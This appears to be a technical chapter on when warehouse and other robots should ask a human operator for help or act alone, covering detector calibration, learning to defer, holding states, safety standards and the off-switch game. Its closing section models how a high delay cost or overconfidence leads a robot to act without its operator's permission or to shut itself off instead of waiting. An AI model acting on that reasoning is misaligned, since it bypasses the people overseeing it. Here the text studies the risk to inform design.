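To turn an alarm into a probability of error, the robot needs to know how often it fails in general. Suppose a detector checks the tight turn before the robot starts it, catches 80 per cent of bad turns and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of good ones. If 10 per cent of turns are bad, then out of 1,000 turns the detector correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 90. The probability of error is therefore 80/170, or 47 per cent, after an alarm and 20/830, or 2.4 per cent, without one.

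The thresholds are 2.75 per cent in the side bay and 16.25 per cent in the main aisle, so in both places the robot should now ask if the detector raises an alarm and act if it doesn't. Without the detector, the right choice depended on the robot's location.

If only 2 per cent of turns are bad, the chance of error after the same alarm is 14 per cent. The robot should still ask in the side bay, but it should ignore the alarm in the main aisle. If a company improves its robots without adjusting the detector, a larger share of the alarms will therefore be false.

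False alarms are especially expensive when each one forces a restart. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many a company could afford if the robot responded to every alarm by giving up and starting again. An early stop saves the rest of a doomed run, while a false alarm throws away a good one. The highest affordable false-alarm rate is:

(failed runs / successful runs) × (saving from an early stop / cost of a false alarm)

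If one run fails for every six that succeed, and a false alarm costs five times what an early stop saves, a detector reduces costs only if its false-alarm rate is below 1/6 × 1/5, or about 3 per cent. In simulations, this limit was between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. With a real detector set to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the average completed task cost more than with no detector. Asking a person may cost less than a restart, which would raise the limit, but it may not cost less in a main aisle.

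### Changed conditions and confident errors

An estimate of p, the chance of error, is well calibrated if, among the cases where the robot estimates a 10 per cent chance of error, about 10 per cent go wrong. A detector that is well calibrated in the laboratory can become poorly calibrated when the lighting, the objects or the wording of instructions change, because calibration by conformal prediction assumes that new runs resemble the old ones.

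Podolinsky and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, using ordinary conformal prediction to set a false-alarm limit of 20 per cent. On familiar tasks, the detector raised false alarms in 19 per cent of successful runs and caught 73 per cent of failures before they began. On new tasks, it raised false alarms in 37 per cent of successful runs and caught 62 per cent of failures. If 10 per cent of runs fail, the chance of failure after an alarm is 30 per cent on familiar tasks but just under 16 per cent on new ones. In the main aisle, this drop changes the right choice after an alarm from asking to acting.

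A stricter method limits both false alarms and missed failures, and gives no threshold if the data can't support both limits. With the same 20 per cent limit, it gave no threshold in half of the 14 experiments. In the other half, it kept false alarms within the limit on new tasks 71 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the ordinary method. But it was more cautious, and caught only 37 per cent of failures on new tasks in time.

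Engineers can also prepare the detector for changed conditions by adding more varied runs to its data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, then tested the detector on a physical Franka arm under changed conditions. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if most alarms are real and the detector catches most failures. With one control model, using the extra runs only to calibrate the alarm threshold raised the score from 0.41 to 0.45, and using them for training as well raised it to 0.54. With another, calibration alone left the score at 0.75, and adding training raised it to 0.81. Most of the improvement came from training, so adjusting the threshold alone was not enough.

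Even the improved scores are best compared with those of a detector that always predicts failure, which would have scored 0.73 with the first model and 0.77 with the second because the arm failed so often. The detectors' scores understate what a well-chosen alarm setting can do, because they are averages over a wide range of settings, including some that no company would choose. But the scores with the first model still give little reason to trust the alarms.

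The table shows how a wrong estimate affects the robot with the chilled goods. Each loss is the extra expected cost of the robot's choice compared with the better choice.

| True chance of error | Robot's estimate | In the side bay | In the main aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Acts, loses $29 | Acts, correctly |
| 10% | 20% | Asks, correctly | Asks, loses $25 |
| 40% | 10% | Asks, correctly | Acts, loses $95 |
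| 40% | 2% | Acts, loses $149 | Acts, loses $95 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of four or five can be harmless in one of the two places. The error in the last row does the most harm because the robot is badly wrong and almost certain that it is right.

Confident errors of this kind are hard to remove by calibration. In one of the nine marked scenes, the model's confidence in the right option was only 0.10. To reach a 90 per cent target, the method had to lower its cut-off enough to include that scene, so the robot asked about many scenes where it would have been right. Yuan and colleagues prevent some of these errors by having the vision-language model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before it judges the possible motions. For example, if a user asks for the block to go in the hole on the side of their "dominant hand", and all ten motions lead to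 the right-hand hole, the model without this step tends to approve them and overlook left-handed users. Listing the meanings first gave a better balance between catching the right options and asking too often than telling the model to reason step by step, which made it ask almost every time.

A company can also use its own records to correct the robot's estimates. Suppose the robot estimated a 2 per cent chance of error for each of 100 turns, and eight went wrong. The engineers can replace 2 per cent with 8 per cent in similar cases. The robot will then ask about all such turns in the side bay, where asking costs 11 dollars and acting costs 32, and continue to act in the main aisle. The records must include the cases where the robot asked, along with what it would have done alone, or the engineers will see only the cases where it was confident. But the correction can't show which of the next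 100 turns will go wrong, since they all have the same score. To tell them apart, the robot needs information it isn't yet using, such as the forces at its wheels or a view from the other side of the gap.

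## Learning when to hand a decision to a person

In the methods described so far, the robot estimates its chance of error and compares it with a threshold. It can also learn from records of past cases when to ask and when to act. Most methods for learning this are based on a rule for classifiers that Chow published in 1970.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Chow's rule lets a classifier decline to answer, at a fixed penalty. If a mistake counts as 1 and declining counts as d, the classifier should answer when its chance of error is below d and otherwise pass the case on. With d at 0.2, it answers whenever its chance of being right is above 80 per cent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the difference between 88 and 96 per cent doesn't matter, since the classifier answers either way. A program can therefore learn which side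 of the threshold a case falls on without learning the exact probability.

The robot in the side bay already follows Chow's rule, with d set at 2.75 per cent. When some mistakes are worse than others, the general form of the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) applies. Under that form, the robot passes a case to a person if the expected loss from acting is at least as large as the penalty for passing it on.

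*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for declining to make a prediction. A case may be ambiguous, like a gap almost exactly as wide as the robot, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well, but a robot that has never seen a sheet of clear plastic may be confident that an aisle blocked by one is empty. To catch such cases, the paper describes a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before it reaches the classifier.

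Chow's penalty is the same for every case, as if the person were equally reliable on all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a program that looks for melanoma and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its doubts. Madras and colleagues therefore train the program on the loss of the whole system:

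Total loss = the program's losses on the cases it keeps + the person's losses on the cases it passes on

"Predict Responsibly: Improving Fairness and Accuracy by Learning to Defer" (Madras et al., 2018) describes learning to defer, in which a model learns when to hand a decision to a person by taking that person's errors into account. The paper proves that this reduces to learning with a fixed penalty for each handoff if the person's loss is the same in every case.

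*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train a neural network this way. "Ask" is added to the network's list of possible answers. In training, each past case raises the score of the right answer, and it also raises the score of "ask" if the operator got that case right. Suppose that in one kind of scene the robot's best option is right 90 per cent of the time, its only other option is right the remaining 10 per cent, and the operator is right 99 per cent of the time. With enough data, each score settles at the matching percentage divided by 1.99, the sum of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.99. The best option then scores about 45 per cent, the other option 5 and "ask" 50, so the robot asks.

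Training both parts together also lets a small network specialise. In an example by Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, and the person makes no mistakes on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on both groups does badly on both. If it learns at the same time which cases to pass on, it can leave the larger group to the person and learn the smaller one well.

### What the records must contain

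The training data must show where the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is wrong in 20 per cent of scenes, whether they are dim or have glare, while the operator is wrong in 2 per cent of dim scenes and 30 per cent of scenes with glare. If the two kinds of scene are equally common, the operator's average is 16 per cent, and a robot in the side bay that has only this average will ask about both. In a scene with glare, asking then costs 127 dollars, while acting would cost 80.

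Each record therefore needs the scene, the right action and the operator's choice. The right action is the hardest of these to obtain for a robot, because a robot that passed an object on the left doesn't find out whether passing on the right would have worked. A hospital, by contrast, can often confirm a diagnosis later, whoever made it. Neither Mozannar and Sontag nor Madras and colleagues used robots in their tests. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive messages and chest X-rays, mostly with simulated experts, and Madras and colleagues also simulated the decision-makers.

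An operator's reliability can also change during a shift. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the deferral program a running record of the person's recent right and wrong answers, so that it can anticipate tiredness. In their tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, the program adapted better to changes in reliability than earlier methods did.

Handing over the whole decision can waste information the robot has. Its laser scanner may measure the gap to the centimetre, while the operator can see that the object is an empty cardboard box. The robot might do better to ask whether the box is empty than to ask what to do. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a program that asks the person for a missing fact and combines it with its own data is more accurate than one that lets either side decide alone. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*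 (2026), a program learns to correct an expert's numerical answer before using it.

### Why a fixed cost suits robots badly

The network that chose "ask" by 50 to 45 per cent would also ask in the main aisle, where it should act. Mozannar and Sontag's loss can include an extra cost that varies from case to case, but someone has to supply it. Much of the work on robots still uses the same cost for every case. One method in *PACT* (2026), which studies robots that assist people over a series of tasks, assigns a fixed cost to each interruption and sets its threshold at that cost divided by the cost of an error.

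A network trained with a fixed penalty for delay can't easily adapt when traffic gets heavier, because the penalty affects everything it has learned. It is more practical to learn the robot's and the operator's chances of error separately, and to add the current delay penalty when the robot has to choose.

Another option is to recalculate the rule from the old records. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trained a software agent to decide when to consult a stronger model, then used the same recorded episodes to estimate rules for other consultation prices. But the records contain only situations that arose under the original price, so a robot that rarely asked in the main aisle will have few records of what happens when it asks there.

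### When asking now changes what comes later

A robot's choice to act or ask affects where it will be when it makes its next decision, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't affect which case comes next. Suppose the robot is still in the side bay, detects something lying in the main aisle, and estimates a probability q that it will have to make the tight turn. If it drives on and needs the turn, its best choice in the aisle is to act, at an expected cost of 40 dollars. Asking from the bay costs 7 dollars for the question and the wait, plus 4 dollars for the operator's possible mistake if the turn is needed. The robot should therefore ask before leaving if 7 + 4q is less than 40q, which is true when q is above 19 per cent. A robot that judged only its next movement would not ask, because driving out of the bay is safe in itself. The calculation assumes that the operator can judge the gap while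 the robot is still in the bay.

In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) describe a program that decides whether to hand a patient's treatment over to a doctor now or wait one more step. The program first fits many plausible models of how the patient's condition changes. It then works backwards from the last step of treatment. At each step, it calculates the share of models in which the patient would do better if the doctor took over now than if the program waited and could still call the doctor later. It hands over if that share is large enough and the gain exceeds a penalty for using the doctor's time. The program can therefore call the doctor before anything has gone wrong. Joshi and colleagues tested it on synthetic and medical data, with the same penalty for each handover and a doctor who took over at once.

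*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents, describes the same trade-off. An agent that delays a question may learn whether it needs help, but it may do something irreversible in the meantime.

Planning for later tasks matters more as the penalty for requesting help grows. *Courteous Anticipation* (2026) compared planners for a cook robot and a server robot that share a workspace. When the penalty rose from 0 to 300 seconds, the average task cost rose by 66.5 per cent under a planner that considered only the current task, and by 43.1 per cent under one that also considered how it left things for later tasks. The first planner repeatedly ended tasks in states that made help necessary later.

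### Learning how much autonomy to use

A robot has more choices than full independence and a full handover. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give it four levels of autonomy:

- A person carries out the action.
- The robot proposes the action and waits for approval.
- The robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- The robot acts alone.

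A competence-aware system learns how likely the person is to approve, disapprove or override each action in each situation. It then plans its route and its levels of autonomy together to minimise the total cost of the task, including the person's effort. It must get permission before trying a level it isn't yet allowed to use. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

In one simulation, a delivery robot worked on a campus with crossings and coloured doors. The colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot could learn which doors it was allowed to open only from feedback. The table shows how the robot carried out its actions when it repeated one delivery.

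| Delivery | Person acts | Robot waits for approval | Robot acts while watched | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to find the lowest-cost level in nearly all the situations it still encountered, and about 375 when the deliveries varied. But in the single-delivery test, it never learned the right level for about a tenth of all possible situations because it had seldom or never encountered them, so it would be unprepared if a closed path forced it onto a new route.

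Basich and colleagues also simulated a car that had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car could wait for approval before pulling out. Once in the oncoming lane, it could no longer safely stop to wait, so either a person had to drive or the car had to act with someone ready to take over. Where a robot would have to wait therefore limits the kind of help it can use. Apart from this restriction, the model doesn't include response time.

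The system learns what the person will permit, which may differ from what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who underestimates the robot will cause it to keep asking. Their proof that the robot eventually finds the best levels of autonomy assumes that feedback is consistent and that the robot encounters every situation often enough.

### Learning from the results of help

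Jiang and colleagues judged help by its result instead of by the operator's approval. In their trial with Spot, they tested an alert rule they had trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded episodes which choices lead to the highest total reward, without trying new ones. This method may overrate choices that are rare in the records, so they used a version that lowers its estimates for those choices.

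The records came from 134 simulated missions in tunnels. The network's inputs are the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, the time since its last alert and a map of its surroundings. It estimates the long-term value of asking and of carrying on. It also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. The first prediction is based on periods when the robot was not following human directions, and the second on the area explored after people had stepped in.

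The robot received a reward of 1 for each step that explored new ground and −1 for each step that didn't. An alert followed by help and then progress received between 6 and 11. If nobody helped, the alert received 1 if the robot stayed stuck and −1 if it got moving anyway. An alert therefore gets credit for any progress that follows help, even if the robot would have made the same progress alone.

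To check for this, Jiang and colleagues picked 40 states at random and replayed each in simulation with and without human help. With help, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average (95 per cent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). But because the states were picked at random, the replays don't show whether the robot asked for help when it was most useful.

They also compared the rule with simpler ones in 100 simulated missions, half with expert helpers and half with novices. One used the fixed thresholds from the trial with Spot. A second asked for help when the robot's predicted progress was low on its own and high enough with help. A third, a contextual bandit, learned the best choice for the moment without planning ahead.

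| Rule | Area, expert help (m²) | Area, novice help (m²) | Recovery, expert help (s) | Recovery, novice help (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199 | 190 | 71 | 101 |
| Cut-offs on the two predictions | 219 | 205 | 44 | 64 |
| Contextual bandit | 224 | 206 | 39 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning without the predictions | 220 | 199 | 40 | 46 |
| Full learned rule | 232 | 217 | 29 | 41 |

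The two cut-offs alone gave almost 60 per cent of the full rule's improvement in area over fixed thresholds, so a company that can't train a complete alert rule could start with the two predictions. Planning ahead without the predictions led to no more exploration than the bandit did. All the simulated users answered immediately, so these results don't account for the harm a slow reply can cause.

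In the trial with Spot, each participant supervised three sessions in random order. The robot explored an average of 569 square metres without alerts, 596 with the fixed thresholds and 678 with the learned rule. Participants' workload scores on a standard questionnaire fell from 51.5 without alerts to 43.8 with the fixed thresholds and 39.5 with the learned rule. Average recovery time fell from 14.0 to 11.0 seconds, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants did not trust the robot significantly more in any condition, or find the learned alerts significantly more useful than the fixed ones.

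The trial shows that a rule learned in simulation can work on a real robot with people who are busy with something else. We can't tell from it whether reinforcement learning was necessary, because the only other alert rule tested on Spot was the fixed one. Most participants were novices, and the rule has not yet been tested with an operator who takes three minutes to respond.

Passers-by may not answer a robot's request for help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people did timed tasks in a virtual office while a simulated robot asked them the way. People ignored 45.3 per cent of the 1,260 requests and led the robot to the right room in response to 29.3 per cent. Busy people helped less, and repeated requests made them even less likely to help, but repetition made no significant difference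 to people with free time. A robot that took account of each person's helpfulness, their workload and its own past requests did about 1.5 times as well as robots with simpler models, and asked less often.

### Answers the robot never hears

A robot's own decisions determine which answers enter its records, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If the robot acts alone, it doesn't learn what the operator would have said, and if it asks and obeys, it doesn't learn whether its own choice would have worked.

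Suppose the robot in the side bay has asked three questions in dim light and the operator got one wrong. The robot estimates the operator's chance of error at 33 per cent, which puts its threshold for asking at 35 per cent. Its own chance of error in dim light is 20 per cent, so it stops asking. If the operator's true chance of error is 1 per cent, each decision now costs 80 dollars on average instead of 11, and the robot won't correct its estimate because it gets no new answers from the operator. An operator this good gets one of the first three questions wrong only about 3 per cent of the time, but a robot that meets hundreds of kinds of scene will wrongly stop asking in several of them.

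The opposite mistake, overrating the operator, tends to correct itself because the robot keeps asking, sees the operator's wrong answers and can revise its estimate. Selective labels therefore tend to leave a robot asking too little.

Learning when to defer is even harder when human answers arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that learns this while in use. The model gets human answers only for the cases it passes to experts, and only after a delay. The penalty for passing them another case changes with how busy they are.

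### How a penalty for questions can backfire

Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the reward for each question the robot asks. In *DialFRED* (2022), where a program learns to ask questions for a simulated household robot, finishing the task adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01 and each question subtracts 0.05. To be worth asking, a question must therefore save more than five steps or raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

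Early in training, the robot may not yet be able to use an answer well. Suppose an answer raises its chance of success by only 3 points. Each question then loses 0.02 on average, and the robot learns to stop asking. After more practice, an answer might have raised that chance by 30 points, but the penalty has created a selective labels problem, because the robot no longer gets any answers to practise on.

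*CAVEN* (2023) offers some evidence that penalties for asking do harm. In its experiments, a simulated robot trained to find the source of a sound did better when it was not penalized for correct questions. Removing that penalty creates a problem in physical work, because a robot waiting for an answer blocks the main aisle for just as long when its question was correct as when it was needless. The robot would learn that waiting does no harm whenever the answer turns out to be useful.

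Removing the penalty isn't enough if the robot gets no guidance on what to ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to fetch objects from vague instructions, such as "bring the cup" in a home with several cups. When they rewarded only progress on the task, the robot did little better than chance. When they also used a language model to reward relevant questions, it beat the other systems by 19 to 40 percentage points. Its success also rose with the number of questions it was allowed.

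*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained software agents with a reward for asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. The reward is designed so that an agent cannot score well by never asking. On new tasks, the trained agents improved both at asking when they needed to and at avoiding unnecessary questions.

A sensible schedule for a robot would start in simulation, where needless questions are harmless, with no penalty for asking. Once the robot can use the answers, the penalty would rise towards the measured loss caused by delay. By then, the simulated operator should also take as long to reply as a real one.

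### Buying the missing answers

Recording the robot's own choice before it reads the operator's answer takes almost no extra work, but the record covers only the cases in which the robot asks.

To learn about the others, the robot can sometimes ask at random. The agent in *Ask Your Advisor* did this for about 150 training episodes, then followed a fixed rule with no random questions. If the chilled-goods robot asks at random in 2 per cent of 1,000 decisions in the main aisle, it asks 20 extra questions. Each costs 25 dollars more than acting, or 500 dollars in total. In the analysis, each answer counts as 50 decisions.

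Twenty answers are too few to estimate the operator's error rate reliably. Asking stops being worthwhile in the side bay when that rate reaches about 8 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it is lower, a company needs about 35 correct answers in a row, which at this rate of asking takes 1,750 decisions for each kind of scene. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that most research takes such data for granted, and treats the cost of questioning experts during training as a budget to manage.

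A company can avoid the wait by showing the operator recorded scenes later. Twenty scenes would then cost 20 dollars, for the operator's attention, instead of 500. But an operator may do better reviewing recordings in a quiet hour than answering live. The recordings and answers also don't show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

Random questions also use up people's patience. Nanavati and colleagues' robot asks more deliberately. It may approach someone whose helpfulness it doesn't know, partly to find out whether that person is worth asking again.

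### Learning when mistakes are permanent

A robot that chooses at random between asking and acting wastes time on some questions and can cause damage that no later lesson repairs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can learn only from a mentor's answers. It tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. A low average error rate is not enough, because 1,000 decisions that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe leave only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one altogether.

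"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a harmless setting, and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. It can then ask only when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Over time, both its total extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero.

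*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also do their task well. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If ten numbers describe each situation, ten times as much experience lowers the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall by only about 10 per cent. Both results are mathematical, and neither has been tested on a robot.

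In both models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, and nothing gets worse while the agent waits. But if a robot is carrying chilled food, the food warms while it waits. If the robot asks for help in every unfamiliar place, the food may spoil before it arrives, even if the robot never makes a wrong turn.

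## Safe ways to wait and limits on acting alone

A robot carrying chilled food can move out of a warm aisle while it waits for an answer. A carrier can pull into a side bay, a forklift can lower its load, and a legged robot can sit down. Choosing a better way to wait makes the delay less harmful, which can change whether the robot should ask at all.

### How a holding state changes the decision

In the main aisle, the robot with a 10 per cent chance of error should act, because acting has an expected cost of 40 dollars and asking costs 65. Suppose it can drive to the side bay in one minute and back in another. Each minute costs 20 dollars while it blocks traffic on the way to the bay and 2 dollars after that. If it sends its question before leaving, a three-minute wait costs 20 dollars for the first minute and 4 for the other two. The trip back adds 2 dollars, the question 1 and the operator's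 possible mistake 4, so asking costs 31 dollars in total. This lowers the threshold for asking from 16.25 to 7.75 per cent, which is below the robot's 10 per cent chance of error, so it should now ask.

Sending the question before driving to the side bay saves 2 dollars compared with asking on arrival, because the robot drives while the operator reads. The robot should also photograph the obstacle before it leaves, since the operator can't judge the gap from a picture of the side bay.

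More generally, let w₁ be the delay cost per minute where the robot stands and w₂ the cost in the holding state. If the robot needs s minutes to get there and r dollars to return, moving pays when:

(w₁ − w₂) × (T − s) > r

Here that means 18 × (T − 1) > 2, so the detour is worth taking if the wait is longer than about 67 seconds. But each percentage point in the chance of a 400-dollar accident during the detour adds 4 dollars to its expected cost. If that chance is above 2.25 per cent, the robot would do better to attempt the tight turn at once.

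Returning goods to cold storage is harder to justify. The $5,000 load that warms by 0.2°C a minute loses only $2.50 of value in half an hour. If a detour to a nearby cold store costs $5, it is worthwhile only if the wait will last more than about 40 minutes or a safety deadline is close. Cooling slows further deterioration but doesn't restore lost shelf life.

The table puts common holding actions in rough order, starting with those that are easiest to undo and require the least judgment.

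| Holding action | How to undo it | What the robot must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the spot | Drive on | Whether this is a safe place to stop |
| Lower the load | Lift it again | Whether the space underneath is clear |
| Move to a side bay | Drive back | Whether the route and the bay are free |
| Return goods to the cold | Repeat the trip | Whether the goods can stand the delay and the journey |
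| Put the load down and leave it | Come back for it, if nobody has moved it | Whether the load is safe unattended |

A robot can work down this list and take the first action that makes the expected wait acceptable. Stopping comes first because almost any robot can do it with little understanding of the scene, but some robots should start with a different action.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. A category 2 stop leaves the power on.

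For a robot on two legs, the difference determines whether it stays upright. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report that current humanoids weigh 66 kilograms on average and warn that one that fails badly may fall and trap whatever is under it, such as a pet or a toddler. They call stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to putting humanoids to work.

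An early version of Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, had an external safety controller and fell over if it lost communication with that controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The company later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit can come to a controlled halt when it loses contact. Even so, every Digit at a customer's site works behind barriers.

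Its successor, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting is a better way to wait than standing because a seated robot has less far to fall. A standing robot also needs power to keep its balance, and Digit 5's battery lasts 90 minutes, so it can't stand and wait indefinitely. These are the company's descriptions, and they don't yet show how well Digit 5 works among people. The robot will ship in 2027, according to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026).

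A suspended load poses a similar problem. If the power goes off, brakes may hold the arm in place, but a suction or magnetic gripper can drop its load. Keeping the power on holds the load up, but people below it remain at risk. If the space underneath is clear, the robot should lower the load before asking its question.

A vehicle in the middle of a junction shouldn't simply stop either. The standard SAE J3016 defines a "minimal risk condition" for driverless vehicles as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the fault, the vehicle might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to its depot. A vehicle at level 4 of the standard's scale, which drives itself within set limits, must be able to reach this condition without human help. Aurora's trucks follow this principle by pulling off the freeway if a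 request goes unanswered.

"Minimal" still allows some risk. A car that has stopped in a live lane may have no safer option and still be at risk of being hit from behind. The definition also covers crashes but not delay. When stopped robotaxis fill a street, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, each one could meet the definition even if an ambulance were stuck behind them. A company therefore needs its own estimate of how much each stopping place would delay or endanger other people.

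### What the standards cover

The rules for how a robot should wait depend on how it moves. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse carriers. It requires brakes that engage when the power fails and a system that detects people in the truck's path and stops it in time. These rules make stopping a sound default for a four-wheeled truck.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies to industrial robots such as factory arms and to the workplaces around them. It requires that a loss of power doesn't create a hazard, so an engineer has to check what the gripper will do with its load. But the standard was written mainly for fixed arms, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out, and such an arm can't fall over or block a corridor.

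Neither standard covers balance. When experts proposed a new standard for balancing robots, ISO noted that ISO 3691-4 excludes these machines and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. In mid-2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it at stage 30.20, when a committee comments on the text. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028.

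The draft is for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it doesn't cover hazards from work in freezers. A balancing robot that carries frozen goods would therefore need a separate assessment of those hazards, even after ISO publishes the standard.

Most of these rules concern how a machine stops and what happens when something breaks. They don't set how likely an error must be before a robot should ask a person, so a carrier can comply with ISO 3691-4 and still ask far too often or too rarely.

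### Backup reflexes and safe failure

When a person would answer too late, a second program can sometimes take over. In *AEGIS*, Chen (2026) simulated a robot arm run by a small vision-language-action model, with a model about nine times as large in reserve. A small network uses the first model's internal activations to score the risk that the run will fail. After the first fifth of the run, the larger model takes control if the score is high enough and keeps it for as long as the danger lasts. A cap limits how much of each run the larger model can control.

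The small model alone failed in 646 of 700 runs. AEGIS rescued 10.1 per cent of these, or about 65, with the larger model in control for 38 per cent of the steps. Two comparison systems used the larger model just as much but ignored the warnings, and they rescued 4.6 and 5.1 per cent. The warnings roughly doubled the number of rescues, but about 580 of the 646 runs still failed. A robot with this system would still need a holding state and a person to call.

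The small model's poor record also made the test easier in one way, because an unnecessary switch had few good runs to spoil. Chen cites a study of language models in which a very accurate failure predictor lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points by interrupting work that would have succeeded. Such interruptions could do much more harm with a warehouse robot that succeeds in nine turns out of ten.

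*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot decide whether it can carry on. The software compares the camera images with what the camera should see, given the robot's joints and recent movements. If part of the image is covered, the software tries to reconstruct the missing part and checks the resulting movements before the arm makes them. If the camera keeps sending the same old image while the arm moves, the software stops the arm because there is nothing to reconstruct.

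In simulation, covering part of the image lowered the success rate of the model π0 from 93 to 49.3 per cent, and ActFovea raised it to 90.3. ActFovea recovered less when the images arrived late, raising success from 76.2 to 86.0 per cent. It stopped the arm in every trial where the picture froze, and it did not lower the success rate on undisturbed tasks.

The software stops relying on its own judgment only when it lacks fresh information. But Yu and colleagues tested it on the kinds of disturbance they had built it to handle, and on simulated arms, for which halting is a reasonable response to failure. With a frozen camera, a walking robot would have to find a safe posture and a lorry would have to leave the road, both without being able to see.

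### The off-switch game

Waiting may eventually do enough harm that acting without permission looks better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of the choice between deferring to a person and going ahead. In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

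Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, and that the human always knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, the next best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this advantage Δ, and for a human who never errs it is:

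Δ = min(average gain from good outcomes, average loss from bad ones) = min(0.8 × 10, 0.2 × 20) = min(8, 4) = 4

The first number is what waiting gains over switching off, and the second is what it gains over acting. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot believes the action could turn out good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Howard's value of information, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

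But waiting carries no penalty in this game. With a penalty of k, announcing the plan and waiting is worth 8 − k. If k is above 4, a robot that maximises expected value will act without permission, even though it still has the uncertainty that was supposed to make it defer.

When the delay cost is too high, the robot does whatever it would have done without help, which may be to refuse the task. Suppose the action is good with a probability of 0.6, so that acting is worth −2 on average, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 6 before subtracting the delay cost. If the delay cost exceeds 6, the robot switches itself off.

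A robot also has less reason to wait when it is more confident. If it estimates a 0.98 probability of a good outcome, it expects to gain only 0.4 from waiting, so a delay cost of 1 is enough to make it act. If the true probability is 0.8, waiting would have been worth 3 more than acting, after subtracting the delay cost. An overconfident robot can therefore act without asking its operator even when the delay cost is small.

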